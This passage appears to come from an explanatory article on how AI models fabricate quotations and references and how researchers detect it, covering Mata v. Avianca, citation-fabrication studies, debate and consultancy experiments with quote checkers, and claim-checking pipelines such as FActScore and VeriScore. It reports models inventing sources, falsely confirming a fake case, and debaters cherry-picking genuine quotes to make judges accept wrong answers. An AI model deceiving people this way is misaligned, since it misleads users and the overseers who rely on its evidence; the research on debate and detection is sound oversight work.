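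That is more than the 22 or so that would overlap if the two faults were unrelated, so misleading quotations and factual inaccuracies tend to occur together. Some of the overlap may come from journalists who recorded the same bad quotation under both headings. But at least half of the answers with a misleading quotation had no significant factual inaccuracy. In the others, the quotation might have supported the error or had nothing to do with it. An answer with accurate facts can also mislead by leaving out context, a fault the journalists rated separately.

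The court case *Mata v. Avianca* is a clearer example of invented quotations supporting a wrong conclusion. A passenger sued the airline over an injury, and the airline replied that he had sued too late. His lawyers filed a brief citing decisions, several of them made up by ChatGPT, that seemed to show that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had written.

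In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel, of the federal court in Manhattan, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. His ruling describes the decisions as "non-existent judicial opinions with fake quotes and citations". One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and its answer was yes. The judge also dismissed their client's claim against an airline as too late. The airline's lawyers had discovered the inventions when they looked for the cases and could not find them, but few readers of a chatbot's answer have an opponent with that much reason to check it.

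### References that do not exist

Researchers have counted invented references more thoroughly than invented quotations. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked GPT-4o in June 2025 to write six literature reviews on mental health, each with at least 20 citations. They looked up all 176 citations in several databases, and checked the journal issues for any they couldn't find there. They counted a citation as real if a publication closely matched its title and authors, even if other details were wrong.

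Of the 176 citations, 35 (20 per cent) did not exist. Another 64 were real but contained errors, most often in the digital object identifier (DOI), a code that links to the cited work. Altogether, 56 per cent of the citations were invented or inaccurate, although the article's conclusion gives the share as "nearly two-thirds".

The reviews covered three disorders that differ in how well known they are and how much they have been studied. For each, GPT-4o wrote a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments, such as apps. The table shows how many citations in each review were invented.

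| Disorder | General review | Specialised review |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression (most studied) | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder (least studied) | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |

The lower rates for depression fit the theory that models invent more where their training text is thin. The pattern for specialised reviews is less clear, because they had more invented citations for two of the disorders and fewer for the third. Each cell of the table comes from a single review, so one unusual answer could change it a great deal.

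GPT-4o gave a DOI for 33 of the invented citations. Twelve of the DOIs did not work, and the other 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects. A reader who followed one of those 21 links would need to compare the titles to discover the problem.

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 subjects and checked all 636 citations. GPT-3.5 invented 55 per cent of its citations and GPT-4 18 per cent. GPT-4o's similar rate of 20 per cent two years later doesn't suggest much progress, but the two studies covered different subjects, and Walters and Wilder's were mostly broad topics of the kind set for first-year students.

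### Real sources that do not support the claim

An assistant with web search can look up a reference instead of recalling it, but it can still invent one. The EBU describes a ChatGPT answer that linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Neither the article nor an official policy of that name exists. Gemini and Copilot also made up credible-looking links, according to heise online's *European Broadcasting Union*, a news report on the study. More often, though, the link works but the page doesn't support the claim.

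Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, measured this on a much larger scale and with newer models. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask specialists about subjects such as medicine, law and home repairs, and put them to ten models with web search from five companies. They then downloaded the cited pages and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, compare each page with the sentences that cited it. After they had removed pages that they could not retrieve or assess, 761,495 citations remained. GPT-4o-mini scored each one on this scale:

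| Score | Label | Relation between the answer and the page |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Supported | The page supports every claim. |
| 4 | Amplified | The page supports the claims, but the answer leaves out a critical qualification. |
| 3 | Contradicted | The answer reverses a claim on the page or drops its hedging. |
| 2 | Misattributed | The page has only loosely related evidence. |
| 1 | Fabricated | The page supports none of the claims. |

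Seo and colleagues report that 30.6 per cent of citations "distort their sources", but this figure covers only scores of 1 and 2, and is better described as the share of citations whose page does not support the claim. Scores of 3 and 4 are closer to distortion in the ordinary sense, because there the answer misstates something on the page. A claim labelled "fabricated" may also be true, since the model could have taken it from another page or from its training.

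The rate varied between models, from 12.3 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9 per cent for the worst. GPT-5's rate was 42.3 per cent, but it also cited the most suitable kinds of source, and about 42 per cent of its citations were to official bodies. A reader who noticed only the source's name could therefore find GPT-5's unsupported claims unusually convincing.

A low failure rate per citation can still leave many long answers with at least one failed citation. Only 13.1 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's citations failed, but its responses averaged 12.7 citations, and 62.9 per cent of the responses had at least one that failed.

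Seo and colleagues call their failure rates conservative because forum pages, which they expected to be among the worst sources, were the hardest to download. Other parts of their method could make the rates too high. For the models from OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they assumed that each citation covered the two sentences before it, though it may have been meant for only one. They also kept at most 50,000 characters of each page, so they would have missed evidence further down a long document. GPT-4o-mini's judgments agreed closely with the majority verdict of three people on a sample of 200 citations (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the model's reading of the text it was given, but the comparison didn't test whether that was the right text.

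### What could have caused the errors

All of these studies tested finished products, so none can show what training on human approval contributed. Results differ widely between companies, but each company chooses its search system as well as its training methods. In the data from Seo and colleagues, 88 per cent of the variation in how well citations supported claims was between companies, and 12 per cent was between models from the same company. They think the search system explains most of the differences in citation quality, but the comparison can't separate the effect of search from the effects of training or of how each company attaches citations to text.

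Comparing two models that use the same search system removes part of the problem. In Perplexity's reasoning model, 18.0 per cent of citations failed, against 34.1 per cent in its ordinary model. The reasoning model also cited about half as many sources. The failure rates of xAI's two models, one of which is also a reasoning model, differed by at most 2.1 percentage points. The Perplexity result suggests that a model's own handling of sources can matter a great deal. But both companies' models had been through training that outsiders can't inspect, and neither pair consists of the same model before and after training for approval.

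## Quote checking in debate experiments

A program can check whether quoted words appear in a source, as the journalists did by hand for the news assistants. Researchers built such a program for experiments on debate, in which two language models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than the people do. The proposal rests on the assumption that telling a lie is harder than refuting one.

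### Debate and consultancy

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on QuALITY, the reading-comprehension questions that Wen and colleagues also used. They chose questions about old science fiction stories so that judges would have no outside knowledge of them. Like Wen and colleagues, they cut each question to two options, one right and one wrong. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the question, the options and what the debaters wrote.

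In a debate, two copies of a model each defend one option for three rounds. In each round they write at the same time, in at most 150 words, and can see what both sides wrote in earlier rounds. The judge then picks an answer.

Khan and colleagues compared this with consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had devised in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case of RLHF. A single model, the consultant, argues for an option the researchers assign, with no opponent. The judge can ask it questions between rounds. Consultants could write 300 words a round, so judges read about as much as in a debate. The assigned option is wrong half the time and the judge doesn't know when, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50 per cent of the time.

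### How the checker works

Khan and colleagues gave debaters and consultants the same tool for quoting the story. It works in four steps:

1. The prompt tells the model to put tags around any words that it quotes from the story.
2. A program removes the punctuation from both the quotation and the story and puts them in lower case. This is called normalisation.
3. The program looks for the normalised quotation as one unbroken run of characters in the normalised story.
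4. If it finds the quotation, it labels it as verified. If not, it labels it as unverified.

The judge and the opposing debater can see the labels in the transcript. The judge's instructions are to trust only verified quotations. If a debater quotes something without the tags, the program doesn't check it, and the judge is supposed to treat it as unverified.

James Lind wrote in his *Treatise of the Scurvy* that "oranges and lemons were the most effectual remedies for this distemper at sea". If this were the source, the checker would treat three quotations as follows.

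| Quotation | What the program finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Oranges and lemons were the most effectual remedies for this distemper, at sea." | A match, once it has removed the capital, the extra comma and the full stop | Verified |
| "the most effectual remedy for this distemper at sea" | No match, because Lind wrote "remedies" | Unverified |
| "vinegar restored every man who took it" | No match | Unverified |

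The one-word change gets the same label as the invention, though a reader would consider it much less serious. A quotation shortened with an ellipsis would also fail, because removing the dots leaves two phrases that are not adjacent in the source. The wording of a verified quotation, however, always appears in the text, apart from differences in punctuation and capitals.

### Earlier versions

The verified and unverified labels come from a project at Anthropic. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan describes a "somewhat strict" pattern search that sorted tagged quotations into these two categories. The unverified label covered harmless copying errors as well as fabrication, so even a count of unverified quotations would not have given a fabrication rate.

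Anthropic's project trained the debater rather than only prompting it. A version of Claude 2 wrote one opening statement for each option, and its reward depended on how strongly a judge model preferred that statement to the other. This is approval training with a quote checker added. In early runs, the debater learned to begin its defence of a wrong option by conceding that the other option might look correct at first glance, a habit the judge model favoured. A quote checker can't catch this, since it involves no quotation. The problem went away when the researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent, compared with about 67 per cent for a judge that saw no arguments.

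Michael and colleagues used people as debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. Each turn could have 750 characters, including up to 250 of certified quotations. The judge saw the quotations highlighted in yellow, with numbers showing their position in the story. The rest of the text was not certified, so a debater could still lie there.

GPT-4 also took the debaters' role in some sessions. Its prompt included a warning that any quotation not copied word for word would lead to immediate disqualification. Michael and colleagues report that GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and that between a quarter and a third of its quoted text repeated earlier quotations. They don't report how often it tried to invent a quotation.

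### Accuracy with a judge who can't read the story

The main results from Khan and colleagues are for debaters and consultants based on GPT-4-Turbo.

| What the judge had | Model judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The model judge did little better with a consultant than if it had believed everything the consultant said. With the full story it was right 92.5 per cent of the time, so debate closed about 60 per cent of the gap in accuracy between knowing nothing and reading the text. Debate also beat consultancy for every model judge on a larger set of 400 questions.

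The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 21 judges, who made 953 judgments on 47 questions. The difference was statistically significant whether the judges could question the models or only read a finished transcript. The 60 per cent figure for judges with no help comes from a separate test with 24 questions, so debate's gain over no help is less certain than its gain over consultancy.

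In the earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues, human judges were right in 84 per cent of debates between people and 74 per cent of consultancies with people. When GPT-4 argued instead, debate had no advantage (78 per cent, against 80 per cent for consultancy). One reason was that GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong option, but only 60 per cent when a human consultant did.

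Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong judgments and assigned one or more causes to each. In 74 per cent of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong option. In 67 per cent of the mistakes in debate, the debater with the correct option chose poor quotations. Misquotation by the side with the correct option contributed to 3 per cent of the mistakes in consultancy and none in debate. No category covers judges who believed an invented quotation supporting a wrong option. The closest category, judges who went along with a wrong consultant despite having no plausible evidence, accounts for 14 per cent of the mistakes in consultancy.

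Most of the judges seem to have used the quotations. Of the 16 who filled in a survey, 81 per cent said they mostly relied on quotations to decide.

### Removing the quotations

To find out how much the quotations contributed, Khan and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The debaters could give only their own arguments in one version, only quotations in another, and both in the third, as in the main experiment.

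Without quotations, the judge was less accurate in both debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues explain that a model arguing for the wrong answer can lie more easily when it doesn't have to quote. A debater could make up a different plot in which its answer is correct, and a judge who has never seen the story couldn't tell which plot was real.

Judges were much more accurate when they saw only quotations than when they also saw the models' arguments, so the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. Models can still fabricate freely in the arguments, because the checker only examines text inside the quotation tags. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment because people find text with arguments more natural to read.

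The ablation removed the quotations as well as their labels, so it shows that quoting the source helps the judge, but it can't show how much harm invented quotations without labels would do. Measuring that harm would have required letting the debaters quote without checking their quotations. The test also used only a model as judge.

Labelling a quotation as unverified helps only if the judge heeds the label. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations after being told not to trust them. They list this among the judges' biases and say they revised the prompts to reduce it, but they don't give a rate. In the simple model, whether fabrication is advantageous depends on the chance that a rater catches an invention. The checker brings that chance close to 100 per cent for tagged quotations, but it falls again when a judge ignores the label.

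### Selecting for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when debaters become more persuasive. They used best-of-N, in which a model writes several versions of an argument and a second model picks the one it rates most convincing. Like the judge, the second model can't read the story. Best-of-N selects for approval without changing the debater, so it is a substitute for approval training and may not have all the same effects.

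The researchers ranked 20 debaters in a tournament, using four models with different amounts of best-of-N selection or revision after criticism. Within each model family, the stronger debaters used more verified quotations, and GPT-4-Turbo used very few unverified ones. Weaker debaters were more likely to use quotations that were fake or only loosely matched the text. To identify fakes, the researchers looked for quotations of more than seven words with no similarity to anything in the story, a test that would usually miss altered quotations.

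The selection process probably explains part of this link. The checker labelled the quotations before the second model chose between arguments, so that model could mark down an argument with an unverified quotation. Wen and colleagues' reward models could not do this. Stronger language models may also copy more accurately, and debaters were reminded to quote exactly during the criticism step, which may have contributed too.

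In debates, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Added persuasiveness helped debaters more when they argued for the correct option than for the wrong one. In consultancy, however, judges became less accurate as best-of-N selection made the consultants more convincing. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers, which leaves more room to improve their arguments for wrong ones.

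The consultants had to use the same checker, so they probably didn't become more convincing mainly by inventing quotations. In the transcripts, consultants quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong option and avoided the ones that would disprove it. This matches the cherry-picking Wen and colleagues saw in their trained models. A quote checker can therefore reduce invented quotations without making a model's answers more reliable.

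### Genuine quotations for wrong answers

A verified label shows that the words are in the source, but the debater may still misrepresent what they mean. In the Lind example, the checker would reject "the most effectual remedy for this distemper at sea" but accept "the most effectual remedies for this distemper at sea". A debater could use the second phrase to praise vinegar, because the program checks only the quoted words and not the start of the sentence, which names oranges and lemons.

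The sample transcripts in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* contain several real cases. One question asks where a character called Dan took another, called Blote, in a flying machine. The correct answer is a prison, and the wrong one is a time machine factory. The argument for the factory has three verified quotations. In one of them, Blote arrives and says that this must be the assembly area, but he is mistaken. The argument for the prison depends on a line in which Dan says that this is where "they do time", which the checker marked as unverified. The line fits the correct answer so well that it is probably genuine apart from a small difference in wording. A judge who strictly followed the instructions would have had better-verified evidence for the wrong answer.

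Another transcript concerns an elderly passenger, Mrs. Perkins, and a crew member called Johnny. The argument for the correct option presents one verified line, in which Johnny laughs and asks a question, as his reaction to two different events. The argument for the wrong option attributes a verified quotation to Mrs. Perkins, although the speaker addresses her as "Grandma". Journalists found the same fault in news assistants.

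An opposing debater can expose the use of a genuine quotation to support a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues publish a debate about why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold weapons to two Cuban agents. The correct answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats. The debater defending the wrong answer, that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans, quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quotation is genuine and seems decisive, and the judge at first gave the wrong answer a 70 per cent probability.

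The other debater then pointed out that this conversation came before the event that mattered, and quoted a later line in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge also used the position numbers to ask for the text around the first quotation, and the debater arguing for the wrong option had to supply part of it, including the moment when Pashkov pockets the invoice. The judge finished 99 per cent sure of the correct answer. In a consultancy on the same question, where the consultant argued for the wrong option, the judge did not reach the correct answer.

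Judges in the human consultancies, which had no opposing debater, saw an average of 5.8 per cent of the story in quotations certified as genuine, compared with 3.5 per cent in the human debates, but they were less accurate.

A checker also can't confirm that something is absent from a text. Participants in the same study advised consultants with the wrong option that, when a judge asks for evidence for the other answer, they can reply that the story has none. This reply contains no quotation to check, but an opponent can refute it with a single line from the story.

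### Other tasks and open sources

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, using 128 questions from each of nine datasets, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were equally strong or weaker models. Three of the datasets came with an article that only the debaters could read. For these, the debaters and the judge had a tool to check whether a quoted passage was in the article.

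Debate beat consultancy on all nine datasets, but Kenton and colleagues note that consultancy is easy to beat because half of the consultants deliberately defend a wrong answer. A judge who answers alone is a tougher comparison. On the tasks with a hidden article, debate beat a judge who answered without the article but not one who could read it. On the other tasks, debate had a small advantage or none over the judge answering alone.

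They also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. Judges were then as likely to believe a consultant who chose the wrong answer as one who chose the right one. When another debater argued against the model's choice, judges accepted wrong choices much less often and right choices slightly less often. Stronger debaters made the judges more accurate, but by less than Khan and colleagues had found, and best-of-N selection had little effect.

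These results suggest that the benefit of debate in the QuALITY experiments depended heavily on the judge lacking a text that the debaters could quote. In earlier tests, Khan and colleagues also found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate usually gave lower accuracy than letting the model answer directly. On very hard science questions, the debaters didn't know enough to build a persuasive argument. A model's knowledge of chemistry or history is spread through its parameters, so there is no passage to match it against.

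Most questions people ask a chatbot don't come with a single fixed text to check quotes against. Michael and colleagues expect debates on open-ended questions to need links to web pages, and debates about computer programs to need a way to run the code. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work for questions that depend on a large body of published research.

The matching step would still work on a web page, but the program would first have to fetch the page and keep a copy, since pages change and some are behind a paywall. If it kept only the start of a long document, as Seo and colleagues' study did, it would mark genuine quotations from later in the document as unverified.

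A verified quotation from the narrator of a fixed story is also reliable evidence, because whatever the narrator reports is true for the purposes of the question. A web page can be wrong, so matching a quotation to it shows only that the page contains those words. The source itself can even be invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, ChatGPT supplied the text of court decisions that it had made up, and a checker that used this text as its source would have verified any quotation copied from it.

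## Automated detection of fabricated claims in long answers

Most details in a long answer are not quotations, so a program that checks them against outside evidence has to work out what the answer claims before searching for that evidence. Other detection methods use no outside evidence and instead compare several answers from the same model, or read the model's internal activity as it writes.

### The claim-splitting pipeline

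Most programs that look for evidence follow five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, so that "he repeated the trial" becomes "Josiah Pellowe repeated James Lind's scurvy trial".
3. It drops anything that nobody could check, such as advice, opinions and fiction.
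4. The program searches the web, or a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, for passages about each claim.
5. A language model reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed *FActScore*, a simpler version for biographies. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A model split each biography into atomic facts, freelancers corrected the split, and other freelancers checked each fact against Wikipedia. The average biography had between 26 and 41 facts, depending on the system, and cost about $4 to check. When two people checked the same biography, they agreed on 88 to 96 per cent of the facts.

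Min and colleagues then replaced the second group of freelancers with programs. The table shows the share of facts that were supported, according to people and three of the programs.

| Who or what checked the facts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT without evidence | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
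| Small Llama model with passages and a second test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

Without evidence, ChatGPT accepted far too many false facts. With evidence, the best program for each system came within 2 points of the human score, which Min and colleagues call an error rate below 2 per cent. But this is a difference between averages, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. If 60 of 100 facts have support, a program that wrongly rejects 10 of them and wrongly accepts 10 others gets the score exactly right despite 20 wrong verdicts. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than the small Llama model did, but its mistakes mostly went one way, so two of its three averages were further from the human score than Llama's.

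In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the method to other subjects with a checker called SAFE, which searches Google. They also published LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions on 38 topics that call for long factual answers. SAFE rewrites vague claims and then tests whether each is relevant. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) report in *VERISCORE* that SAFE took 35 minutes to process 100 claims with GPT-4 when no steps ran in parallel. They also found that it extracted trivial claims such as "3.2 is a number", and split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place."

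Their own checker, VeriScore, combines the first three steps. A model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, and extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, along with any times, places or other modifiers needed to identify it. Raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93 per cent of the time, but Song and colleagues had asked them to choose the list with the least uncheckable content, which VeriScore was designed to produce.

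### Factual precision and F1@K

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that have support. A model can raise it by making only a few safe claims, so SAFE introduced a second measure, F1@K, which VeriScore also uses:

precision P = S/T, recall R = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

In F1@K, S is the number of supported claims, T is the number of extracted claims, and K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. Song and colleagues set K for each kind of question to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers, which gave values from 11 to 32. Their printed formula for S also divides by T, which must be a slip because they define S as a count. A later paper, *Only Say What You Know* (2026), uses the median number of supported claims instead, so K can have different meanings in papers that report F1@K.

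Suppose that K is 40. The table compares a short, careful answer with a long, careless one.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Long | 50 | 34 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The long answer scores higher although it has 16 unsupported claims and the short one has 2. When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K), so adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the short answer, adding a guess with a 31 per cent chance of being supported would raise the expected score. F1@K therefore rewards guessing, though less than benchmarks with no penalty for wrong answers do.

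Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours longer answers. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote about half as many sentences per answer as an earlier version and scored 43.5, compared with the earlier version's 56.0. They attribute the difference to lower recall. Using scores like these as training rewards also causes problems, and in the earlier experiments it led to shorter and off-topic answers.

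### The vinegar answer, claim by claim

The table splits the answer about Lind's trial by hand and gives the verdict that a good checker should reach for each claim.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Vinegar worked best in Lind's scurvy trial. | Contradicted |
| Lind ran the trial aboard HMS Salisbury. | Supported |
| Lind ran the trial in 1757. | Contradicted |
| 83 per cent of the sailors who took vinegar recovered within a week. | Contradicted, if the checker notices that only two sailors took it |
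| The acid in vinegar tightens the small blood vessels of the gums. | No evidence |
| This tightening stops the bleeding. | No evidence |
| Josiah Pellowe was a surgeon. | No evidence |
| Pellowe repeated Lind's trial. | No evidence |
| Pellowe got the same result. | No evidence |
| Lind called vinegar "the most effectual remedy for this distemper at sea". | Contradicted |
| Lind wrote the *Essay*. | Supported |
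| The *Essay* appeared in 1757. | Supported |
| Lind first published the findings in the *Essay*. | Contradicted |

Three of the 13 claims have support, so the precision is 23 per cent. That is low enough to raise suspicion, but a model could easily increase it to 57 per cent by adding ten true facts about Lind's life, and its conclusion would still be wrong. Precision gives every claim the same weight, so the answer to the question counts no more than the date of a book.

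F1@K can even score the wrong answer above the correct one. The reply "Oranges and lemons worked best" contains one claim, which is true. With K at 11, the lowest value that Song and colleagues used, that reply scores 0.17 and the vinegar answer scores 0.25.

An argument can also reach a false conclusion from details that are all true. In the QuALITY experiment, for example, a claim checker would pass each of Houghton and Sheehan's genuine but irrelevant figures. It would catch the false conclusion only if it extracted that conclusion as a claim and found evidence against it, because none of the five steps tests whether the details support the conclusion.

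### How the split changes the score

VeriScore keeps a claim's modifiers together, so it would probably extract "Lind ran the trial aboard HMS Salisbury in 1757" as one claim. The wrong year would make the whole claim unsupported, even though the ship is correct. If VeriScore split the rest of the answer the same way, it would extract about seven claims, none of them supported, and the answer's precision would fall from 23 per cent to zero.

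*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) describes a real news summary that said a man had died of measles, although the article said only that he had measles when he died and that the cause was unknown. The atomic claim "the man died of measles" mixes a true part (he died) with an unsupported one (the cause). Cattan and colleagues split the summary further, into short questions and answers that each cover a single relation, such as who died and how. The summary scored 7 out of 12 with their method and 1 out of 5 with claims in the style of FActScore. For 27 per cent of the verbs and other predicates in their data, only some of these smaller parts had support.

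Splitting an answer into claims that are too small loses context. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. If the claim is shortened to "France has a population of 64.5 million", a checker might compare it with a figure for another year or for the whole country. The TriQua system stores the year and the exclusion as separate attachments to the basic statement. The checker receives all of it but scores each part separately, so a correct figure still counts when the year is wrong.

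Systems differ widely in how finely they split answers into claims. From the same 200 answers to LongFact questions, VeriScore extracted 10,686 claims, while RefChecker, which reduces each claim to a subject, a relation and an object, extracted 5,198. The splitting model can also change what the answer said. Two language models judged that 7 to 9 per cent of RefChecker's claims did not follow from the original text, compared with 3 to 4 per cent of VeriScore's.

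*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found fewer problems in a manual check. Two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. The answers were about people and other entities that are easy to describe in short statements, and splitting answers into claims works best on such subjects.

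### Missing evidence and disproof

A checker's verdict on a fabricated detail depends on how the detail is wrong. Sources usually contradict an altered detail, such as the year 1757, because they give the correct one. But nothing contradicts a wholly invented surgeon like Pellowe, because nobody writes that a surgeon of that name did not exist. A search for the name finds nothing, as it might for a real but obscure surgeon.

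In a study by Song and colleagues, three people judged 320 claims extracted by GPT-4 against the search results for each. The results supported 55 per cent of the claims and contradicted 9, or 2.8 per cent. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the results did not mention some part of the claim. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so the search results neither support nor contradict most of the claims it counts against an answer.

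Some of those claims may well be true. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned the two together, and a long manual search did not settle the question either. A claim that one event "solidified" a person's reputation is also hard to verify, even if the event and the reputation are well documented.

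Checkers disprove claims more often when the evidence is a full page on the subject. Min and colleagues examined 30 statements from Perplexity that people had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia. For 13 of them, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the statement. For another 7, the checker had to read the whole page and notice what was missing, such as a film that would have been on an actor's page if she had appeared in it. The human checkers had marked 3 of the 30 by mistake.

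### Accuracy and cost of recent checkers

Researchers have since tried to make the pipeline more efficient and reliable. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes a single model that extracts and judges all the claims in an answer together. FastFact (2025) relies heavily on what the checking model learned in training, so it searches less.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, checks whole sentences where it can. It maps which people, places, dates and other items a sentence connects. If the connections form one compact group, a model checks the sentence as it stands. If they form a long chain or separate groups, the model judges each connection, then runs another search for any it could not settle.

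To compare the systems, Wang, Du and colleagues took human-checked claims from an existing benchmark and traced them back to 5,020 sentences in 380 answers. They also used two scientific benchmarks. The table gives results with GPT-4o-mini as the checking model, except for VeriFastScore, which uses its own. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported sentences that a system accepts and the share of unsupported sentences that it rejects. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The measure covers only sentences on which a system gave a verdict. Costs are per answer on the first benchmark.

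| System | Sentences with a verdict | Balanced accuracy | Claims checked | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96.4% | 53.5% | 94.0 | 125.0 | 94.0 |
| VeriScore | 73.5% | 64.5% | 33.6 | 45.3 | 33.6 |
| VeriFastScore | 87.9% | 58.4% | 28.3 | 57.1 | 19.6 |
| FastFact | 44.1% | 59.1% | 17.3 | 22.7 | 4.7 |
| ElementCheck | 80.9% | 64.8% | 17.5 | 26.0 | 21.3 |

SAFE was the most expensive and barely better than chance. ElementCheck was as accurate as VeriScore with about half as many claims. Both scored about 74 per cent on the 2,468 sentences that they and FastFact all covered. ElementCheck did better only when the systems also had to distinguish claims that the evidence disproved from claims that lacked evidence, scoring 57 per cent to VeriScore's 52, where guessing would give 33. ElementCheck also gave verdicts on more sentences, but the test favoured it because results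 were scored by sentence, and a program had to match the other systems' claims back to sentences.

Accuracy alone can hide how many fabricated claims a checker misses. In one test, GPT-4o-mini checked each sentence against ten search results in a single pass. It was 79 per cent accurate but caught only 16 per cent of the unsupported sentences. About 80 per cent of the sentences had support (calculated from the published rates), so a program that accepted every sentence would have been slightly more accurate. Giving the model 20 search results lowered the share of unsupported sentences it caught to 11 per cent. Searching again for the doubtful parts raised it to 52 per cent, and the full version of ElementCheck reached 56 per cent.

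GPT-5.1 flagged 80 per cent of the unsupported sentences in the full version, but it also flagged a third of the supported ones. Supported sentences are about four times as common, so these rates imply that only about 37 per cent of the sentences it flagged were unsupported.

A checker may also get worse when developers switch the model it runs on. VeriScore's combined score, which multiplies balanced accuracy by the share of sentences with a verdict, fell from 47.4 with GPT-4o-mini to 35.6 with GPT-5.1, mainly because it gave verdicts on fewer sentences. FastFact's score rose from 26.1 to 46.2 with the same switch, but was only 27.3 with the open model Qwen3-235B. ElementCheck's score varied less, from 52.4 to 65.9 across five models. Prompts written for one model may not suit another, so a published accuracy figure applies only to the model that produced it.

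Scores for whole answers look much better. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared TriQua's scores with human ones on 157 ChatGPT biographies. The correlation was between 0.89 and 0.91 with five different checking models, and the scores were off by about 8 points on average. Biographies are an easy case, because each subject had a Wikipedia page and the program searched only that page. The correlation also measures only how well a system ranks answers, not how often it is right about a particular detail.

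Splitting claims into parts doesn't always help either. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger also tested short claims that came with the relevant evidence. A model that judged each claim whole scored an F1 of 86.2 per cent, compared with 85.9 for TriQua, 83.6 for VeriScore and 81.1 for RefChecker. This F1 measures agreement with the correct labels and has no K. With a smaller model, judging claims whole beat TriQua by 4 points. TriQua rejected an entire claim if it wrongly rejected even one part. The test didn't include searching for evidence, where using a short, specific claim might produce better results than using a long one.

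Automated checking has become cheaper, but it still costs money. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 scoring 400 answers with OpenAI's models, or about $2.60 each, so they trained small open models to do the scoring instead. Chen and colleagues built a faster checker for training, but it still needs a pool of large models and a search for every claim.

### Detection by repeated sampling

A model that lacks a fact often gives a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy. A program asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "3 July" and "the third of July" count as one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

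semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

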